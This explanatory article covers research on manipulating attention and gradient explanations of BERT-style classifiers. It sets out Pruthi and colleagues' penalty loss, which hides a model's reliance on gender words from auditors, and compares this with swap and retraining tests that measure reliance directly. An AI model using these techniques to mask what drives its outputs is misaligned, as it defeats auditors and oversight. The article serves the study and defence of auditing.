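# Attention and gradient explanations trained to hide which words a language model relies on

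## Attention weights, gradients and what it means to rely on a word

Attention maps and saliency maps shade each word of a text according to a score taken from inside a language model. Readers commonly assume that the darkest words drove the model's output. Developers use these maps to find faults in their models, and outsiders can use them to check whether a model uses information it shouldn't, such as a person's gender. Since 2019, however, researchers have trained and altered models so that both kinds of map show low scores for words the models use.

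*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that uses gender words to sort short biographies into physicians and surgeons. It labels a text that begins "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis" as "physician", but the accompanying heat map leaves "Ms." blank. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the development team who must judge what the model relies on, might wrongly conclude from this map that gender played no part.

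De-Arteaga and colleagues, who collected the biographies, audited occupation classifiers this way, looking at attention on words such as "she" and "he" to verify gender bias. They wrote that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive" (quoted in Pruthi and colleagues). Whether little or no attention on "Ms." is evidence that a classifier is free of gender bias depends on what attention weights measure.

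### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. BERT, a Google model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, according to Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. The model has an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The list has 768 entries in the smaller version of BERT. BERT adds two more vectors to the embedding, one for the token's position in the text and another that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to.

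Attention is the operation that lets these vectors exchange information. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, the model computes a query vector $q$ for the position it is updating, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for every token $i$. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, gives each token a raw score. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

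$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Suppose the input is "Ms. practices medicine" and the raw scores are 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the value vectors are (3, 0) for "Ms.", (0, 1) for "practices" and (1, 2) for "medicine", the output is about (2.24, 0.58). An attention map shows the weights but not the vectors, although a word's contribution to the output is its weight times its vector. If the weight on "Ms." were halved and its vector doubled, the word would contribute the same amount but look half as important on the map.

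In the simplest classifier that Pruthi and colleagues study, attention operates once, directly on the embeddings, and the weighted sum goes straight to the final classification step, so each weight belongs to one word. BERT runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. It stacks these groups of heads in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads and the larger one has 24 layers of 16, which makes 144 or 384 separate sets of weights for every position in the text. Because no single number is "the attention on Ms.", an auditor has to pick a layer and then average the weights across its heads or look for the highest one.

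She also has to remember that from the second layer upwards, the vector at the position of "medicine" already contains some information from "Ms.", so an attention weight on that position applies to a mixture of words. Pruthi and colleagues remark that practitioners often overlook this mixing.

For classification, BERT places a classification token (CLS), which stands for no word, in front of every input. Its vector collects information from the other positions layer by layer. For the prediction, the model takes only the final version of this vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix and applies softmax to get a probability for each class. The attention weights from CLS to the words are therefore the obvious ones to plot, but they show only part of the computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 paper on fast classifiers, cites evidence that the CLS vector is a poor bottleneck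 that discards useful context held in other tokens and intermediate layers.

When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention could make models more interpretable. They observed that individual heads appear to do different jobs, some related to syntax, and gave example pictures as support. Such pictures can suggest what a head does, but they do not measure how much the output depends on any word.

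### Gradient saliency and its refinements

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output, or the loss, changes as a token's vector changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined it for images by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's coefficient measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image. The coefficients of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, so the size of each derivative measures that pixel's importance.

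For text the derivatives are taken with respect to the embeddings, so each token gets a whole list of numbers, which then has to become one score. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, use this normalised form:

$$a_i = \frac{|g_i \cdot x_i|}{|g_1 \cdot x_1| + \dots + |g_n \cdot x_n|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ is the gradient for that token, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the numbers in $x_i$. The loss is computed on the model's own prediction. If the three dot products for "Ms. practices medicine" are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, the scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The absolute value removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the answer. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) justifies multiplying by the input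 with the linear case, where the output is a sum of coefficients times inputs and each product is that input's contribution.

Wang and colleagues list the reasons many researchers have trusted gradients more than attention. A gradient depends on all the model's parameters, is exact when the model is linear, and closely approximates the model near the input. But the approximation holds only near the input, which causes two problems.

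One is noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives of an image classifier fluctuate sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input, computes the saliency map $M$ for each noisy copy, and averages:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

On their images, more than about 50 copies brought little visible change. With text, the noise goes into the embeddings.

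The other is flatness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network with one input: $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives the input no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

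$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. In the small example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

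Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all inputs sum to the model's output at the real input minus its output at the baseline. An auditor can check this sum with two queries to the model. The check can catch errors in the calculation, but it does not determine how the total should be divided among the words.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive equal scores, and plain gradients meet this condition as well. These inputs include every vector between and around the embeddings of real words, but a developer only has to preserve a model's outputs on actual text to keep its accuracy.

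### Explanations from queries alone

LIME and SHAP are perturbation methods, which alter the input and observe only the output, so they need no access to weights or gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It deletes random sets of words from a text and records the model's answer to each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

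SHAP scores come from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a feature's score as the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The scores sum to the model's actual output minus its expected output before any features are revealed.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can thus both account for the whole output and still assign different amounts to the same input. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers rises by 1 when its inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, while SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, concede that preferring either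 answer is "somewhat subjective". There may therefore be no single correct heat map, even when the developer is honest.

### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

Reliance, or token dependence, is the extent to which a model's output would change if someone replaced or removed a token. If the classifier changes its answer to "surgeon" when "Mr." replaces "Ms.", it relies on the title, regardless of what an attention or gradient map shows. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model relied on. Its plausibility is how convincing people find it.

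Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for her, since she will act on it. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would decide well because they would learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

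An explanation can also look absurd but be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, and the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in its training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

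Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and testing it by erasing those parts to see whether the decision changes. No single test of this kind has become standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

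If the explanation does not highlight "Ms.", the auditor can conclude only that one internal quantity, such as an attention weight or a gradient, is small at that token in the model she was given. She needs evidence about whether the model relies on the title before she can say that it made no difference.

### The developer as adversary

An ordinary adversarial attack leaves the model unchanged and alters an input, perhaps by swapping a word, until the output is wrong. The manipulations described here change the model instead, so they can affect explanations even for biographies the developer has never seen. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the adversary is the person or organisation that built the model and has full access to its internals, while outsiders interpret it. The developer controls the training data, the training objective and the architecture. The auditor sees the finished model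 but has no unmanipulated version to compare it with.

Auditors vary in how much of the finished model they can see. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, a 2025 paper on manipulated audits, cites the view that oversight requires at least the ability to query the model, and notes that access to internals is often unrealistic. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, also from 2025, likewise describes fairness audits that work from queries and outputs. An auditor who can only query the model cannot compute attention weights or gradients, so she has to accept whatever map the developer sends, even though it could be fabricated. The experiments on attention and gradients deal with a harder case, in which the auditor has the weights and computes the map correctly but is still misled.

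Perturbation methods can also mislead. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, describes experiments in which LIME and SHAP gave fair-looking explanations of models that discriminated. The survey uses the term "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair model through such explanations.

In an objection that applies to all of this work, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so a determined researcher can always find a case where a method fails. They argue that it would be more useful to ask how faithful the method is for particular models and inputs. That seems right for a developer debugging her own classifier, where a rare failure does little harm. It is less helpful to an auditor, because the model she sees is not a typical one. The developer chose it and may have built it so that the method fails.

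## Measuring whether a model relies on a word

An auditor can find out whether a classifier relies on "Ms." by changing the word and observing the output, without using any explanation. It makes sense to do this first, so that she can compare any heat map with a measurement.

Two tests can measure whether a model relies on a word. In the retraining test, an auditor trains a second model on texts without the gender words and compares its accuracy with the original's to see how much the task needs those words. In the swap test, the auditor keeps the finished model, replaces each gender word with its counterpart (or masks it), and counts the outputs that change to see whether this model uses the words. The swap test requires only query access to the model, while the retraining test also requires the training data and the means to repeat the training.

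### What the task needs and what the model uses

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the first quantity algorithm reliance. They point out that it depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. For a single finished model $f$ they define model reliance:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

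Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary expected loss, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is its expected loss when each case takes the feature from another, randomly chosen case and keeps everything else. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. If a classifier errs on 3% of biographies, and on 9% after the auditor shuffles the gender words among them, its model reliance is 3. The ratio is undefined for a classifier that makes no errors, so the difference between the two losses, which Fisher and colleagues offer as an alternative, is more useful in that case.

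However, measuring only the loss in accuracy can miss some reliance. If a swap turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, accuracy stays the same even though the output changed for two people. Counting changed outputs is therefore better for an audit of gender bias.

The two tests can give different results on the same classifiers. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and trained classifiers to predict the title from the rest of the biography. One classifier recorded only which words occur, one averaged word embeddings, and one was a recurrent neural network with attention. When they deleted first names and eleven gender words ("he", "she", "mr", "ms" and so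 on) and trained again, accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the task hardly needed those words. But when they swapped the gender words in the test biographies and gave these to the original classifiers, 5.5%, 12.2% and 4.6% of the predictions changed, respectively, which is more than 4,500 biographies for each classifier and shows that the classifiers did use the words.

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names in the same step as they swapped pronouns and titles, so these percentages do not completely isolate the effect of the pronouns and titles. Some predictions may have changed because a name was missing.

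### Four tasks with a known dependence

To show that an attention map hides a model's reliance on certain words, a researcher must first know that the model relies on them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore chose or built four classification tasks in which certain words, which they call impermissible tokens, should be necessary for high accuracy.

The occupation task uses surgeons and other physicians from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection. People in the two groups describe themselves in similar words, and more than 80% of the surgeons are men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened this imbalance by cutting the number of female surgeons and male physicians tenfold, so that gender words would help a model a lot in telling the two groups apart.

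The gender identification task uses Wikipedia biographies, each labelled female or male solely by its pronouns. Biographies with no pronouns or with both kinds were discarded, so a model can classify every remaining biography correctly from the pronouns alone.

In the sentiment task, each text is a film review followed by a distractor, the opening sentence of a randomly chosen Wikipedia page. Every word of the review is impermissible. The distractor contains no information about whether the reviewer liked the film, so a model that ignores the review can only guess.

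The last task is to predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school accepted the student. The impermissible tokens are the student's rank and percentile, which the referee gives at the end of the letter.

For each task, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT once on the full texts and once on texts with the impermissible tokens deleted or made neutral. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

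| Task | Impermissible share of tokens | Test texts | BERT with the words | BERT without them | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 6.5% | 5,037 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 2.2 |
| Gender identification | 7.6% | 1,127 | 100 | 72.8 | 27.2 |
| Film review with distractor | 45.5% | 1,821 | 90.8 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
| Reference letter | 1.6% | 4,094 | 74.7 | 68.2 | 6.5 |

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the first three comparisons with both the original code and their own version of BERT. They could not obtain the reference letters, which are private. On the film reviews, accuracy without the review was again close to chance. The other two gaps were smaller. Without the gender words, BERT reached 95.8% or 95.2% on occupations, depending on the version, and 82.3% or about 81% on gender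 identification.

### Does unchanged accuracy prove reliance?

Pruthi and colleagues then train models that place almost no attention on the impermissible tokens but mostly keep their accuracy. They argue that this would be impossible if the models did not still use those tokens. They are drawing a conclusion about one model from the retraining test, which concerns the task. The conclusion follows only if no model could be as accurate without those tokens.

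Many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore take all the models of a given type whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's, and find the lowest and highest model reliance among them. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every accurate model of that type must use the feature, so accuracy alone proves reliance. But they left computing this range for neural networks as an open problem, so for BERT the retrained model has to stand in for it.

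Retraining a model without the words is better at showing that they are unnecessary than that they are necessary. If the retrained model is just as accurate as the original, the words are certainly unnecessary. If it is less accurate, the words may be necessary, or the training may have failed to find a good model.

This kind of failure is not a serious worry for the film reviews, since a randomly chosen distractor cannot reveal the sentiment. High accuracy therefore proves that a model uses the review, but not which of its words matter. The argument is also strong for gender identification, because the pronouns define the label and even the best retrained model reached only 82.3%. A model that stays near 100% is almost certainly using the pronouns.

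The occupation task gives weaker support. The gap of 2.2 points amounts to about 111 of the 5,037 test biographies. Sampling error alone does not explain it, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.4 to 3.0 points if the two accuracies are treated as independent. However, the gap was only 1.3 points in the replication with the original code, so differences between training runs matter for gaps this small.

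The accuracy threshold that Pruthi and colleagues used to select their models was also close to the accuracy a model can reach without gender words. They saved a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. Among the checkpoints within 2% of the original accuracy, they chose the one with the least attention on the impermissible tokens. A checkpoint with about 95.2% accuracy would have been eligible, but a model without any gender words reached 95.0% in their experiment and 95.8% in the replication. Their manipulated versions of BERT scored between 97.1% and 97.4%, which seems to be good evidence that these models used gender words, although a swap test on the same models would have been more direct.

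The reference letters show most clearly that other models can exceed a retrained model's accuracy without using the removed words. BERT reached 68.2% without the ranks, while the simplest classifier in the study reached 74.2% and a recurrent network (BiLSTM) reached 74.7%, the same as BERT with the ranks. One manipulated BiLSTM scored 74.2%, slightly below the BiLSTM retrained without the ranks, so its accuracy is no evidence that it used them.

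The gap can be small even when many predictions depend on gender. If a biography contains both "Mr." and "surgical career", the original model may classify it by "Mr.", and the retrained model may still classify it correctly from "surgical career". The gap counts only the biographies for which the rest of the text was not enough.

### A pronoun swap on 1,000 biographies

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor receives a finished classifier that sorts biographies into surgeons and physicians. She draws 500 women's and 500 men's biographies at random from the kind of text the classifier will process in use, and records the classifier's answers. She then changes "she" to "he", "Ms." to "Mr." and so on in the women's biographies, does the reverse in the men's, and records the answers again. Of the 1,000 answers, 60 change.

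Her estimate is that the swap changes 6.0% of predictions. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is

$$0.060 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.060 \times 0.940}{1000}} = 0.060 \pm 0.015$$

or roughly 4.5% to 7.5%. It applies to biographies like those in her sample, with an even mix of women and men.

Some classifiers change their answer after almost any edit, so she runs a control. She swaps place names, such as "Memphis" for "Nashville", and only 8 answers change. Of the 60 answers that changed when she swapped the gender words, 52 were "surgeon" with male words and "physician" with female words, and 8 were the reverse. An unstable classifier would produce a more even split. She can conclude that the classifier uses the gender words, and that male words make it more likely to answer "surgeon".

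Even if none of the 1,000 answers had changed, she could not have concluded that none ever would. She could have said with 95% confidence only that the true rate of change was below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 changed results in a million biographies.

Counting changed labels also misses smaller effects. A swap may lower the probability of "surgeon" from 0.97 to 0.70, which leaves the label as it is but could matter to an employer who ranks candidates by score. If the classifier returns probabilities, the auditor should compare those too. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, do this for hate speech detection. They replace the words for one social group with those for another and compute

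$$IU(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\left(x^{(g')}\right) \right|$$

where $f_{\hat{y}}(x)$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original text, $g$ is the group mentioned in that text, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the text rewritten for group $g'$. For a fine-tuned BERT, the average on one set of online comments was 3.17 percentage points for race, 0.66 for gender and 1.27 for religion. For Qwen3-4B, a small generative language model that answered from a prompt, it was 2.55, 2.41 and 3.32.

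With more than two groups, the formula can hide reliance, because it averages over the other groups before taking the difference. If the original probability is 0.6 and the two rewritten versions get 0.5 and 0.7, the score is zero although both rewrites changed the probability. An auditor who compares three religions should therefore keep the pairwise differences.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues also tried to rank models by fairness, using a separate set of validation texts. Swap results on the validation texts predicted swap results on the test texts more reliably than any of the explanation methods did, and for the generative models the validation and test rankings agreed perfectly. This comparison favours the swap test, because the results being predicted are also swap results. But it does suggest that swap results are stable from one sample to the next, which an auditor needs in order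 to generalise from 1,000 biographies.

### Deleted words and unnatural inputs

Deleting or masking a word is simpler than swapping it and works for words that have no counterpart, but it can produce texts unlike any in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a minimal example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, and an auditor then replaces the word with BERT's mask token. The input is now always a lone mask token, which never occurred in fine-tuning. The model hasn't learned what to predict for it, so the output, and any importance score computed from it, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values of the weights.

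Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two datasets and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens in five ways:

- replacing them with the mask token
- blocking all attention to them
- cutting them out of the text
- setting their embeddings to zero
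- averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes proposed by another model

Replacing words with the mask token or blocking attention to them lowered accuracy the least. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token, although both removed the same information. An auditor who set embeddings to zero would have attributed the extra loss to the missing words. The effect is probably smaller for gender words, which make up only 6.5% of the tokens in the occupation task.

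Hase and colleagues acknowledge that removing the word caused the change, since nothing else about the model or the text was different. But it is doubtful whether the change reflects anything the model learned about the word. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) adds that masking important words one after another can closely resemble an adversarial attack.

One remedy is to train the model on such inputs. Hase and colleagues add to every training batch a copy of each text with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) likewise proposes masking tokens in half of each batch during fine-tuning. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, instead mask the tokens that an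 explanation marks as important and then retrain, so that the new model has seen masked texts. None of these methods helps an auditor with a finished model that the developer trained in the ordinary way, because retraining it would produce a different model from the one she needs to test.

Swaps avoid most of this trouble, because a biography with "Mr." in place of "Ms." is still an ordinary biography. But they need care, since "her" can become "his" or "him" depending on the grammar, and a text that begins with "Mr. X" and continues with "she" is as odd as one with a word missing. A good control edit, like the place-name edit above, should disturb the text about as much as the swap does.

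### Proxies

A proxy is an input that carries the same information as the hidden one. Habacker and colleagues note that the list of impermissible tokens in the occupation task did not include names such as "Mark" or words such as "lesbian". A classifier could ignore "he" and "Mr." and still detect from the first name that the subject is a man.

The model retrained without gender words had access to the same names and still reached only 95.0% accuracy. The names therefore undermine the argument from unchanged accuracy only if a manipulated model learned to use them better than the retrained model did, which the accuracy figures cannot rule out.

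Proxies are a more serious problem for a swap test. If the auditor changes "Mr." to "Ms." but leaves "Mark", a classifier that relies on the name will give the same answer. She can conclude that changing the title had no effect, but not that gender plays no part. She can also swap first names, and then words such as "husband", but there is no clear point at which the list is complete.

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles, then trained two new classifiers to predict the subject's gender from the remaining text. They trained on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations so that occupation wouldn't reveal gender. Guessing would be right half the time, but the classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. So many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

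Such a result shows that proxies are available, but not whether an occupation classifier uses them. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for signs of this in attention weights and found that the network trained without gender words gave more weight to "women". A manipulated model could defeat that check in an audit. The researchers also compared how often the classifiers correctly identified the occupations of women and men in the same job. With gender words available, the simplest classifier identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Deleting the words narrowed such gaps, but they remained very large for some occupations. This comparison uses only the classifiers' outputs, but it cannot establish what causes the gaps. The classifier may be inferring gender from other words, or women and men in the same profession may specialise in different fields and describe different work.

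De-Arteaga and colleagues note that swapping the gendered words in a biography shows only which occupation the classifier would predict if the biography had used the words for the other gender. To find out which occupation it would predict if the subject were of the other gender, the auditor would also have to change everything else in the biography that correlates with gender.

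## Training attention away from chosen words

Nobody had tried to influence the attention on gender words that De-Arteaga and colleagues inspected. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which is high when its predictions are wrong. An ordinary loss has no term for attention, so attention settles wherever it helps the predictions. Pruthi and colleagues add a term that grows with the attention on words the developer wants to hide. Training then favours parameters that predict well and give those words little attention.

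### The penalty

The developer starts with a list of impermissible tokens, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.". For each text of $n$ tokens, the list yields a mask $m$, a row of $n$ zeros and ones in which $m_i = 1$ if token $i$ is on the list. Multiplying each attention weight by its mask entry and adding the products gives the attention mass on the listed words, written $\alpha^T m$. The new loss is

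$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^T m)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss and $\lambda$ is a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. The expression inside the logarithm is the attention mass on all the other words. If they receive all the attention, the logarithm of 1 is 0 and there is no penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, training is ordinary.

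With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 4.61 at an attention mass of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.01. A penalty of 0.69 equals the task loss of a classifier that gives surgeon and physician a probability of 0.5 each. With $\lambda = 0.1$, all three penalties are a tenth as large.

Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a developer who does not know which words to hide could list the few tokens that receive the most attention, but they do not test this.

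### How the penalty changes the scores

Training cannot set the attention weights directly, because softmax computes them from the raw scores $s_i$. The effect of the penalty on the scores follows from the derivative of softmax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, give as

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_i(\delta_{ij} - \alpha_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's score thus increases its own weight and reduces all the others. Write $A$ for the attention mass $\alpha^T m$. Adding up the derivatives for the listed words gives $\partial A / \partial s_j = \alpha_j(m_j - A)$, and the derivative of $-\lambda\log(1 - A)$ with respect to $A$ is $\lambda/(1-A)$. The product of the two is

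$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\alpha_j & \text{if token } j \text{ is on the list} \\[4pt] -\lambda\,\alpha_j\,\dfrac{A}{1-A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each score opposite to its derivative, so the penalty lowers the scores of the listed words and raises those of the others. The decreases and the increases each add up to $\lambda A$.

In the earlier example, "Ms. practices medicine" had raw scores of 2, 0 and 1 and attention weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If "Ms." is on the list and $\lambda = 1$, the derivatives are 0.665, −0.179 and −0.486. Subtracting them from the scores gives 1.335, 0.179 and 1.486, and the new weights are 0.404, 0.127 and 0.469. (In real training, a step changes the parameters that produce the scores, and the task loss also affects that step.) After one step, "medicine" has the highest weight. It gained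 far more than "practices" because the change in a permitted word's score is proportional to the attention the word already has. The map therefore keeps highlighting words that seem relevant to the occupation.

The table shows why the logarithm is useful. For $\lambda = 1$, it compares the total push on the listed words' scores with the push from a simpler penalty, $\lambda$ times the attention mass.

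| Attention mass | Penalty | Total push with the logarithm | Total push with the simpler penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

When nearly all the attention is on the listed words, softmax barely responds to small changes in the scores, so the simpler penalty would have little effect. The logarithm makes the gradient a hundred times larger when those words receive 99% of the attention. This matters in practice because one of BERT's heads can give gender words more than 99% of its attention before any manipulation.

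The push weakens as the mass falls, but so does the resistance from the task loss. In a classifier with a single attention step, the derivative of the task loss with respect to $s_j$ is also proportional to $\alpha_j$. For a listed word, the two derivatives add up to

$$\alpha_j(\lambda - b_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the rate at which the task loss would fall if token $j$ received more weight. The score keeps falling as long as $\lambda$ is greater than $b_j$, however small the weight already is. Once a model classifies its training texts correctly and with confidence, there is little loss left to reduce, so $b_j$ is small and even $\lambda = 0.1$ can be enough. But if the model has no other way to get the information, its predictions get worse as the attention falls, and $b_j$ rises.

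### Other losses that act on attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, independently trained models with a related loss. They start from an ordinary model $b$ and train a second model $a$ to make the same predictions with different attention:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of attention weights is from another. On a set of IMDb film reviews, the second model was as accurate as the first, although their attention maps differed widely. However, this loss only requires the attention to change somewhere, so a developer cannot use it to choose which words lose attention.

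Pruthi and colleagues considered adapting this loss by making $\alpha_b$ an artificial map with all its weight on the listed words, so that training would move attention away from them. This fails because KL divides each weight in $\alpha_a$ by the corresponding weight in $\alpha_b$, which would be zero for every permitted word.

Developers can also change attention openly and with good intentions. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a debiasing method that fine-tunes a model to attend equally to words for different social groups, such as "he" and "she". An attention term in training code therefore doesn't prove that the developer intended to deceive.

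### Models with several heads

Each of the twelve heads in a BERT layer has its own attention mass on the listed words. The first version of the penalty for such models computes the term for every head $h$ in the set $\mathcal{H}$ and takes the mean:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \log(1 - \alpha_h^T m)$$

It is the natural choice if the auditor will look at average attention. But she might go through the heads one by one and find a single head that attends strongly to "Ms.". Pruthi and colleagues anticipated this with a second version, which penalises only the worst head:

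$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{max}} = -\lambda \cdot \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \log(1 - \alpha_h^T m)$$

The minimum selects the head with the most attention on the listed words, because its logarithm is the most negative. Suppose one head has a mass of 0.99 and the other eleven have 0.01 each. The average mass is only 9.2%, so an average map would show fairly little attention on those words. With $\lambda = 1$, the mean penalty is 0.39 and the worst-head penalty is 4.61. The worst-head penalty acts on one head at a time, switching as soon as another head has more mass.

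The mean version also gives some protection against head-by-head inspection. No head's mass can exceed the sum over all twelve, so if the average is 0.01%, the head with the most mass has at most 0.12%.

### The attention that the penalty covers in BERT

Of BERT's 144 attention heads, the penalty applies only to the twelve in the last layer, and in each of these only to the row for the classification token CLS, which holds the weights that CLS gives to the other tokens. Habacker and colleagues, who repeated the experiments in 2021, first took the paper to mean that the penalty applied to all layers, until the original authors told them by email that they had used only these rows. The attention masses for BERT were calculated from the same twelve rows.

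The penalty applies only to the CLS row of the last layer, which is the obvious one to plot. An auditor who plots the sixth layer sees attention that the penalty does not cover. CLS can also still collect information from "Ms." in the eleven lower layers.

Pruthi and colleagues also blocked attention between the listed words and the other words in every layer of BERT. An ordinary BERT mixes information between words in the lower layers, so low attention on "Ms." at the top would not be very surprising. CLS could attend to all tokens, but no token could attend to CLS, because CLS would otherwise have passed the information on. These changes make the experiment stricter, but the results come from a modified BERT.

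### Choosing the checkpoint

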